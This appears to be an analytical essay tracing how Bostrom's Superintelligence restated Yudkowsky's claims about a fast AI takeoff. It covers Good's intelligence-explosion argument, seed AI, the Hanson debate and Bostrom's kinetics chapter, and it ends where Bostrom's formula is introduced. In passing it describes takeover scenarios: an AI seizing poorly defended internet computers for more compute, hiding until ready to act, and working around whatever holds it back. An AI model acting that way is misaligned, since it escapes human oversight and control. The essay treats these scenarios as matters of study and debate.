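# How Bostrom's Superintelligence restated Yudkowsky's hard takeoff claims, and whether the hedging changed the argument

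## The question of how fast AI would pass from human level to superintelligence

In writing about advanced AI, a takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to machine intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. Writers have long disputed how quickly this would happen, and the durations they take seriously range from minutes to centuries. People would have several generations to notice and correct a mistake in the slowest takeoff, but no time in the fastest.

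Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did much to set the terms of the dispute. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, argued from 1996 that an AI able to improve itself would probably become vastly superhuman very fast. In 2014 Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which took the same possibility seriously but treated the speed of the transition as a quantity to estimate. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His version of the argument is more cautious, but it is less obvious whether the caution changed the practical conclusions about what people should do about AI or when they should expect to have to do it.

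### The argument from Good to Vinge

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both built on an older idea. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that once machines began to think, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described in 1959 how this could happen through machines designing better machines, and in 1965 he called the process an "intelligence explosion".

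Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there he needed three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses everyone at every such activity therefore surpasses everyone at designing machines, its own designers included.
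2. A better mind does the job better. People managed to build the ultraintelligent machine, so a designer more able than people should manage to build something better still.
3. The improved machine is a better designer in its turn, and so the gains compound.

I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

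It is hard to deny that design is an intellectual activity, but Good's argument depends on the gains compounding, and he didn't say how large each gain is or how long it takes. Suppose that each machine is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, on some agreed scale. Capability then grows a thousandfold in 73 rounds, which takes 73 years if each round takes a year, but less than eleven weeks if each takes a day. Now suppose instead that each gain is half the size of the last, so that 10 per cent is followed by 5, then 2.5. Capability then never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many rounds the machines complete. In all three cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but only the eleven-week case looks much like an explosion.

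Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time, and argues that people who model the process have neglected it. He also lists limits that might stop the process early. For instance, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of what could be done with the same computing power. So Good's argument gives a reason to think that a runaway could happen, but very little information about how fast or how far it would go.

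Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, brought the argument to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that he had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Good had claimed that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that the machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

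Vinge also had a reason to expect the change to be quick. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate what-ifs in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running those simulations at much higher speeds would have a comparable advantage over humans, and that the transition would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He could not say how much faster. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and admitted that he had only analogies to go on.

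That is weak support for any particular duration. To his credit, Vinge described what would happen if his prediction failed. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, there would be some very powerful computers but no runaway. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would have been unable to automate the complex design work behind it.

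Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a word John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for ever-accelerating technical progress. The name stuck, but the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", according to Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thought about the dangers of AI. Burden finds Rees's scepticism reasonable, since the early writers had neither the formal framework nor the observations to support such grand claims. The idea had this reputation when Yudkowsky took it up, and one can read Bostrom's book, with its definitions and formula, as an attempt to supply the missing framework.

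### Recursive self-improvement and seed AI

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the loop in Good's argument, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Ord, who cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the term, uses it very broadly. He includes cases in which people still do almost all of the work, cases in which an AI builds an entirely new system rather than changing its own files, and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in mid-2026, uses the term much more narrowly, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

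Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. That counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's, and the company wrote of the full version, "We are not there yet". Neither definition includes a speed. A laboratory could hand all of its research to its models and still have to wait months for each new model to finish training.

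Yudkowsky's term for the starting point is seed AI. The *Seed AI* entry on the forum LessWrong defines it as an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities, rather than a program for one task) that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with minimal intelligence and reach, then pass, the human level over many iterations.

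In Good's account, the machine surpassed every human being before it designed anything. If a seed AI is possible, self-improvement can start well below the human level, and people who wait for a human-level machine as their warning may find the process already under way.

### Onset and speed

The onset of a takeoff is when it begins, and its speed is how long it lasts. The two are independent, but they are easy to confuse because people who are alarmed about AI tend to say both "soon" and "fast".

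When human-level AI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows are separate questions. Suppose Anna expects human-level AI in a hundred years and superintelligence one day later, while Ben expects human-level AI next year and superintelligence forty years after that. Anna's takeoff is nearly fifteen thousand times shorter than Ben's, yet Ben expects superintelligence 59 years before she does. Evidence about one quantity also doesn't carry over to the other in any simple way. An impressive new model next spring should make Anna less confident that human-level AI is a century away, but it would give her much less reason to revise her estimate of a one-day takeoff.

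The history of the subject shows that a writer can hedge heavily about when a takeoff will start and hardly at all about what comes after. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't affect his three-step argument, because none of the steps depends on a date. Vinge, going largely by the trend in computer hardware, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left to run. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, instead said that it did not know exactly when "the intelligence explosion" would occur, and that it wanted to work out how to make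 the consequences good. It left the date open but more or less took the explosion itself for granted.

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his three classes: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Other researchers put more weight on what people can see happening. On the gradual view, which the same review associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, each improvement is put to use and has observable effects before the next major advance arrives. An eighteen-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's measure, but whether it would also count as gradual in this second sense depends on how much of it happened in public.

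### A confident claim and its cautious restatement

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Burden recounts that it first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned from speeding up its development to studying its dangers. It then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to work on threats from advanced AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects.

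MIRI and Bostrom's institute were in close contact. MIRI published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book-length argument over "hard takeoff" or "foom", Yudkowsky's terms for a takeoff too fast for people to respond to, driven mainly by an AI improving itself. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against him, was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. After *Superintelligence* came out, MIRI produced a reading guide to it, and an online group followed the guide week by week, reaching the chapter on takeoff speed in the post *Superintelligence 6*. Given this contact, ignorance of Yudkowsky's original claim is unlikely to explain why Bostrom's wording differs.

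Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Futures*, found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Its more careful manner does not necessarily make its advice milder. Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, read Bostrom as arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. That is a drastic programme to draw from a book that leaves the speed of takeoff open, so either Goertzel read too much into it or the advice never depended on the speed.

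Yudkowsky confidently claimed that AI would pass quickly from human level to superintelligence, and Bostrom restated the speed of that transition as an open question. Did the practical conclusions change as well?

Someone who hedges a claim may change the probability they give to an outcome, their reasons for expecting it, or the actions they recommend. Suppose an engineer tells a town that the river has a 90 per cent chance of flooding this spring because of heavy snow in the mountains. She recommends sandbags, which cost $20,000 and would protect houses worth $3 million. If she later lowers the probability to 10 per cent, her advice should stay the same, because sandbags that work are worth buying at any probability above two-thirds of one per cent. If she instead keeps the probability at 90 per cent but changes her reason from the snow to a cracked dam upstream, the town should repair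 the dam.

Much of the disagreement over takeoff is about whether precautions for a fast takeoff compete with those for a slow one. If a town can afford either sandbags or dam repair, but not both, the odds of each kind of flood matter a great deal. Precautions against a fast takeoff may likewise use up money, talent or political goodwill that people would need in a slow one. A hedge about speed therefore matters in practice to the extent that the precautions compete.

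Earlier writing on the intelligence explosion shows that a writer's advice can be only loosely related to their confidence. Good had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, and he thought humanity's survival depended on building one early. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote only that it was "possible" for AIs to far surpass human level very quickly, but he still ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI's intelligence being limited.

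Six kinds of evidence help show whether the conclusions changed. The texts show what Yudkowsky and Bostrom each claimed and how firmly, but not who was right. Bostrom's formula sets the rate of improvement equal to the design effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, and working through the mathematics shows which assumptions produce an explosion, but not which of them hold. One can also check whether each strategic recommendation depends on a fast takeoff. Surveys and forecasts record what people expect about when a takeoff will begin and how long it will last, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of either. Measurements of how hard AI is to improve give direct evidence about the quantity Bostrom left open, at least over the range of ability AI has covered so far. Finally, the record of what organisations did after each version appeared often shows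 whether they changed course, though not always why.

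## What Yudkowsky wrote about hard takeoff, 1996 to 2013

Yudkowsky first argued that takeoff would be very fast in November 1996, when he was seventeen, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. He still thought so in 2013, but by then he had changed his main reason, his predicted dates and his advice.

### The doubling series of 1996

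The 1996 argument began with the observation that computing power was doubling about every two years. Human researchers do the work behind each doubling. Suppose that AIs as capable as those researchers take over, and that they run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but the AIs get through the work twice as fast each time. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years:

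2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Yudkowsky concluded, "Computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Lorrey (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quoted this claim and two objections from Robin Hanson. Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the AIs experience them. Lorrey added that the true doubling time was eighteen months, which would cut the four years to three.

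Hanson's second objection is serious. Making a better chip involves physical steps, such as fitting out a factory, that take some time however fast the designers think. If those steps take at least a month per doubling, the doublings speed up until they come once a month and then stay at that rate. Such growth would still be astonishing, but it wouldn't reach infinity. Ord shows that, in general, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero.

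The series also gives a slower takeoff than one might expect from Yudkowsky. The AIs take two of the four years to double their speed for the first time. They reach 32 times their original speed six weeks before the end, and a thousand times about a day and a half before it. Bostrom's later scheme would class a four-year takeoff as moderate. But Yudkowsky expected a real takeoff to be quicker. *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, quotes him calling the series "fairly pessimistic" because it left out any improvement in the quality of the AIs' thinking.

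Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay on the same theme, "Staring into the Singularity", which opened with the doubling series and a date. In the passage quoted by Papworth (2005) in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky combined current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and arrived at 2021. He added that he would like to do it sooner. The date may have been added after the essay was first written, since a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version from before an update in 2000. 2021 passed without a Singularity, which counts against his estimate of the onset but not against the doubling series, because the series starts only once AIs match human researchers.

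In 1996, Yudkowsky's advice was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He reasoned at the time that if moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is, so nobody needs to build good values in. He later decided that a mind able to modify itself would tend to keep whatever goals it started with, and he reversed his advice. He was still just as convinced that the takeoff would be fast. In his case, at least, the strategy depended much more on what goals he expected the AI to have than on how quickly he expected it to improve.

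### The default scenario of 2001

Yudkowsky expected some routes to superintelligence to be slower than others. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave the enhancement of human brains "a relatively long takeoff time". Enhancement is a two-stage cycle, in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves people, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. The surgical methods he had in mind also needed years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy.

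Yudkowsky's dates for the Singularity changed a good deal. *The Plan to Singularity*, written around the time he founded the Singularity Institute, gave 2010 as the target date and 2005 as a better one. These were goals for a project, whereas his earlier date of 2021 was an extrapolation from hardware, but they show how little the date mattered to his other beliefs.

The institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Near the start, he wrote only that a very rapid rise past human level was "possible". A few pages later, he pictured an extremely powerful AI arising from an "ultrarapid takeoff", partly because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario".

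In what Yudkowsky called the default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) as fast as its material circumstances allow. It would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He called the potential for such power unavoidable because the AI could improve itself, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. These are reasons to expect some acceleration, but he did not estimate how much any of them would contribute, so "most likely" was his judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

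The document also contains a different argument for planning around a fast takeoff. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income is conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought that people who design AI should reason like the engineer. A cautious futurist might assume "months or years" from human level to beyond it, but a cautious designer should assume "weeks or hours to superintelligence" and no chance to correct a fatal mistake in the first version.

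Yudkowsky supported this by comparing the stakes of two scenarios. An AI that controls traffic could affect a few million lives, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. On a strict count of lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of the nanotechnology scenario deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic scenario. He did not accept the strict count, but he concluded that people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

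This argument holds even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could accept it, as long as the precautions took little extra work, and Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little". So thirteen years before *Superintelligence*, he had already made a case for precaution that would still hold if the claims about takeoff speed were heavily hedged.

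Yudkowsky favoured different policies from the ones Goertzel later found in Bostrom's book. In his own chapter on policy, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

Yudkowsky has since written on his website that everything he produced up to 2002 is "completely obsolete", and that the Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". The work he calls obsolete includes both the doubling series and the default scenario, so neither is a reliable guide to the details of what he believed by the time Bostrom wrote. But he did not disown the conclusion, since the same page describes an AI that improves itself in a feedback loop that "would shoot upward and arrive at superintelligence".

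### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for a more academic readership in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. He complained that people who dare to discuss human-level AI tend to congratulate themselves and go no further, as if the AI would also stop at that level. He saw "no privileged reason" for AIs to climb the scale of intelligence and then halt "exactly on the human dot".

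Yudkowsky was right that AI has no particular reason to stop improving at human level, but it could still pass through that level slowly.

The chapter also described a "first-mover effect", in which the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold, such as self-sustaining self-improvement. This is recognisably the default scenario of 2001, but Yudkowsky now called the effect "possible" and wrote that a powerful intelligence "may" need only a short time to develop nanotechnology. He published these hedges six years before Bostrom's book, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.

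### "Peter out" or "FOOM"

Yudkowsky was less guarded in "Hard Takeoff," a post he published on 2 December 2008 during his debate with Hanson. It is the most compact statement of his case.

He began with two past cases of improvement. Natural selection put fairly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, which improved at a steady or somewhat accelerating rate. Human brains then stayed roughly constant while working on a growing stock of knowledge, and the returns were roughly exponential or better. Natural selection and the human brain hardly changed while they produced these improvements, but an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is changing the same system that makes the improvements.

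Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the income from a bond. If an investor leaves a fixed sum in a bond and spends the income, the total paid out grows in a straight line:

y = mt

Here t is time and m is the rate of return. If the investor instead uses each payment to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on how much there is already:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 and its income come to $3,500 after fifty years without reinvestment, and to about $11,500 with it.

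An AI's improvement would involve a chain of such relationships, with better hardware, better algorithms and better knowledge of how to find algorithms each improving the others. Yudkowsky claimed that such a feedback loop should either "peter out rapidly", because improvements fail to produce further improvements, or else "go FOOM". A gentle rise would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely.

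The equation Yudkowsky wrote down describes steady compounding, and as a commenter pointed out, the growth rate m can take any value. If m is 0.35 a year, the AI's ability doubles every two years for as long as the equation holds, which is about the pace of Moore's law. An explosion requires the growth rate to rise as well. Yudkowsky evidently thought it would, since he found it odd to suppose that Moore's law would stay exponential "with the improving computers doing the research", but he did not commit to a particular equation. How delicate the middle path is depends largely on which equation one picks, as Ord's analysis also suggests.

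Yudkowsky also argued in the post that a sudden gain in computing power, and not only self-improvement, could contribute to a hard takeoff. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it had already planned would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more. He supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

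Five years is not yet a hard takeoff. To explain how one could follow, Yudkowsky compared the AI to a pile of uranium, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Adding uranium does not change how any atom behaves, but it gives each neutron more atoms to hit on its way out, and at a certain size the reaction sustains itself. Similarly, each improvement the AI makes now runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it is more likely to lead to further improvements. The process may go from subcritical to supercritical without any new idea. Whether it does depends on how close the AI already was to the threshold, which Yudkowsky had no way of knowing.

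Unused computing power of this kind is one form of what writers on takeoff call an overhang, a stock of hardware, data or algorithms that an AI could exploit quickly once it was able to. Yudkowsky suggested two others. The first was the speed of existing hardware. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so a correctly designed AI might think much faster than people. The second was experimental data already gathered, which people might be using poorly.

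The point about processors relied on his suspicion that the brain's parallelism, with billions of neurons working at once, mostly makes up for its slowness. One commenter called this "patently false" and thought the brain was more like a graphics processor. Today's neural networks run largely on graphics processors and similar chips, so the commenter seems to have been closer to right about the hardware that thinking needs. But a factor of twenty million in serial speed still leaves room for a large advantage.

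Yudkowsky drew another reason from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, but humans are vastly more capable, so perhaps there is a point at which a few last changes turn a mediocre mind into a powerful one. He claimed only that the comparison "lightly suggests" this, and noted that the two lineages had been apart long enough to accumulate many separate changes and that the evidence might not apply at all to a mind built by programmers.

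The jump he was most willing to predict would come when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and not just its own source code. He thought the "real FOOM" would occur then, and guessed that the ability would appear at around the same time as broadly human-level thinking. He called this guess untrustworthy, but said he didn't know what else to trust.

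This is less alarming than Yudkowsky's position in 2001, when he asked designers to assume that open-ended self-improvement could start in a system without general intelligence. A commenter concluded that if the explosion cannot start until an AI can rewrite a textbook on AI, people might get "years or decades of warning" from the weaker systems that come first. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might reach this point through a cascade that began at a lower level of ability, in which case the warning could be much shorter.

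Another commenter, luzr, doubted that rewriting source code would matter much. Luzr expected a working AI's code to be small and already close to optimal, and its mind to consist of a vast number of learned connections that the AI could not easily reorganise. This describes today's large neural networks well. Such a structure makes self-modification harder than Yudkowsky's images of it suggest. The objection is weaker against the feedback loop because, as luzr accepted, an AI that can't edit its own connections might still build a better successor.

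### Whether one can rule out a slow rise without a model

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky listed the jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that real development would include, and wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could "predict quantitatively the trajectory of a hard takeoff". He said he would therefore make only qualitative predictions, and gave one, "AI go FOOM".

A commenter named Phil asked whether this was consistent, and whether someone who thinks the process is too messy to put numbers on should just say "I don't know what will happen." Phil could not see how Yudkowsky could allow for a takeoff of an hour or a day but rule out one of six months.

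Yudkowsky replied that predicting a path and estimating the size of a target are different problems. Even if astronomers can't predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, they may be able to calculate how small a region of space, or "keyhole", it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he didn't know how fast an AI would improve, but he thought only a narrow range of speeds would look gradual to humans. He argued that people overrate that range because it is the only one they have lived in. Most of the universe is much too hot or too cold for us, and he thought most possible AIs would likewise be much too fast or too slow.

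The form of this reply is sound. Someone holding a single lottery ticket can't predict the winning numbers, but can be confident of losing because they know how many tickets there are. Astronomers likewise have a theory of orbits and a measured error in the asteroid's position, but Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI.

Without such a theory, the probability of a gradual takeoff depends heavily on what one assumes instead. Suppose a takeoff counts as gradual if it takes between one month and ten years, and that every tenfold range of durations between one hour and one century is equally likely. A gradual takeoff then has a probability of about 35 per cent. If the possible durations run from one second to a million years instead, the probability falls to about 15 per cent. There is no obvious reason to prefer either set of limits, and neither makes a gradual takeoff very unlikely.

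Phil also pointed out that an AI does not start from a random point. People would do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and it would keep relying on the human economy for parts. An asteroid already heading towards the keyhole is much more likely to go through it. This seems the most damaging reply to Yudkowsky, at least for the first years of the process, the only ones Phil was asking about.

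One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued instead that even if a takeoff lasted six months, people would probably be unable to react, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. That may be true, but this argument depends on how well the AI hides rather than how fast it improves. Bostrom would also classify a six-month takeoff as moderate.

Phil cared about this because it could affect what people do. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and some strategy would give humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving it. Suppose the same strategy would also doom humanity in the other 10 per cent of cases, which it would otherwise survive. The strategy adds 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and takes away 10. So even someone who is nearly certain of a hard takeoff shouldn't always plan for one.

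### Hanson's objection

Hanson mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the growth would happen. In their debate, later published as a book, he asked readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to improve them in private, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when it can more or less take over the world. Hanson expected the investor to be sceptical. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but this has usually happened across the whole economy, with firms buying from one another and copying one another's ideas.

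In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated Hanson's position but warned that Hanson had not confirmed the restatement. On this view, any single AI would be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time the rest of the world would contribute more to progress in AI than the AI's work on itself. Growth would speed up as AIs took over more of the world's thinking, and Hanson predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Doubling every month would multiply output by about four thousand in a year, but no single project would get far ahead of all the others.

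Yudkowsky replied that minds do not add up the way economies do. Four chimpanzees do not make one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not the same as one scientist who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. He also argued that past growth is a poor guide to AI, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do. Agriculture, science and computers made humanity richer without giving anyone faster neurons or a larger cortex.

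Hanson had answered part of this in 1998, when he argued that computers had already made engineers much "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from December 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or could use sealed ones from 2018. He doubted that progress would fall to its 1998 level with the older computers or speed up tenfold with the newer ones. If he was right, better computers were feeding back only weakly into chip design, and the smooth record of Moore's law tells us little about what strong feedback would do. But Yudkowsky had no record of strong feedback to support his own view either.

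His reply gives a good reason to think that AIs could outgrow an economy of human brains, but a much weaker reason to think that a single AI would. If a firm can build or rent larger and faster minds, its rivals can too, and the whole economy can reinvest. One project could get far ahead only by keeping its improvements secret or by making them too quickly for anyone to catch up. An argument that relies on the second possibility assumes the speed that was in dispute.

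### The call for return curves in 2013

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating these as separate questions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, he asked whether "an AI trying to self-improve, or a global population of AIs" could reach self-sustaining growth, and he discussed local and distributed explosions in a separate section. He thought the central unknown was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by using its existing ability to develop better hardware or algorithms.

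He illustrated it with the uranium pile again, this time using figures from the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that follow from each neutron, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes and had grown about sixteen-thousandfold when Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken a second and a half.

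Fermi's pile is an awkward example for the keyhole argument. The reaction would grow slowly if k was between 1 and about 1.006, a very narrow range, and Fermi hit it because he was aiming for it. Yudkowsky argued that Fermi understood uranium much better than anyone understands the space of possible thinking methods. He added that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around whatever was holding it back. Both points are fair, but they make the case for a hard takeoff depend on how well people understand and control the process, which the 2008 argument from narrow targets had left out.

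Yudkowsky then described what the world might look like for different values of k. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". He supposed that w units of mental work produce only log(w) units of improvement, so 1,000 units of work produce about 6.908 units of improvement, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting those brings the total to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

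Whether computer chess is evidence for a fizzle depends on the scale used to measure progress. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows chess programs gaining rating points along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But a lead of 100 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use, means an expected score of 64 per cent, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. The chess record does show that diminishing returns are ordinary, and not the contrived "fairy tales" that Yudkowsky had called them in 2008, but it doesn't settle which scale matters for an AI trying to improve itself.

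If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", the view he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion. As evidence for this last case, he noted that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently did not get exponentially harder. In a footnote, he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve brains by design.

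He did not claim that any of this was decisive. He wanted each side of the dispute to write down its return-on-investment curves and say which curves the historical record rules out, so that their claims could be shown to be wrong. He doubted that precise calculations were possible, and he said people probably couldn't know when an intelligence explosion would happen.

Others at his institute had already adopted cautious wording. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, part of a survey that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published in 2012, says that we "may see" an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. Yudkowsky recommended the finished survey to readers waiting for Bostrom's book.

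In a report published a year before *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky presented the returns to self-improvement as an open quantitative problem, so the doubts did not begin with Bostrom. Yudkowsky still defended the hard takeoff view, and nearly fifty pages of the report come under the heading "Some Defenses of a Model of Hard Takeoff".

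## What Superintelligence says about takeoff speed, and what it softened

Bostrom devotes one sixteen-page chapter of *Superintelligence*, *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion* (Bostrom, 2014), to how long a machine would take to go from human level to radical superintelligence. He sets aside the question of when anyone will build such a machine. He analyses the speed of takeoff in terms of two other quantities and hedges most of the steps, but his conclusion is much closer to Yudkowsky's than the manner of the chapter suggests.

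### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Bostrom pictures a graph of the most capable AI's ability over time, with horizontal lines marking key levels. The lowest is the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The takeoff begins when the AI reaches this line. The civilisation baseline, well above it, is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. The takeoff ends higher still, at "strong superintelligence", when the AI is vastly more able than humanity as a whole. Bostrom fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 level, so the endpoint doesn't move if people later become cleverer or better equipped.

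Bostrom measures takeoff from human level to the point where an AI surpasses all of humanity combined. If an AI surpassed every individual scientist within a week of reaching human level but took another twenty years to reach that point, its takeoff would be slow by his measure, even though its early progress would seem fast to most people living through it. When Yudkowsky told designers to assume "weeks or hours to superintelligence", he may have meant an earlier endpoint, so his durations and Bostrom's are not strictly comparable.

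As it improves, the AI may pass the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. Bostrom adds in a note that this may happen over a period of time, as the AI overtakes its human research team on one task after another. Katja Grace, who wrote the reading group's post on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, used Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from this point. If Google makes searching 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. At that rate, the feedback from Google's product into its own work would take a very long time to matter.

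Bostrom separates his three classes of takeoff by what people could do during each. In a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, they could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties, and most of their earlier preparations would be obsolete. A moderate takeoff of months or years would leave time to respond with existing institutions and security systems but not to develop new ones. In a fast takeoff of minutes, hours or days, everything would depend on preparations already in place. These boundaries are loose, since a takeoff of three weeks falls between "days" and "months". In the next chapter, Bostrom counts weeks as fast.

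He then gives the case against his own conclusion. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. No change of that size has ever happened in a few years or less, so the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero, and the idea "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". Yudkowsky had argued that past growth is a poor guide to AI. Bostrom presents the historical objection in its strongest form, but in the next paragraph he still concludes, "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive."

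### Why a human-level AI might be easy to improve

The reasons he gives are organised around a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

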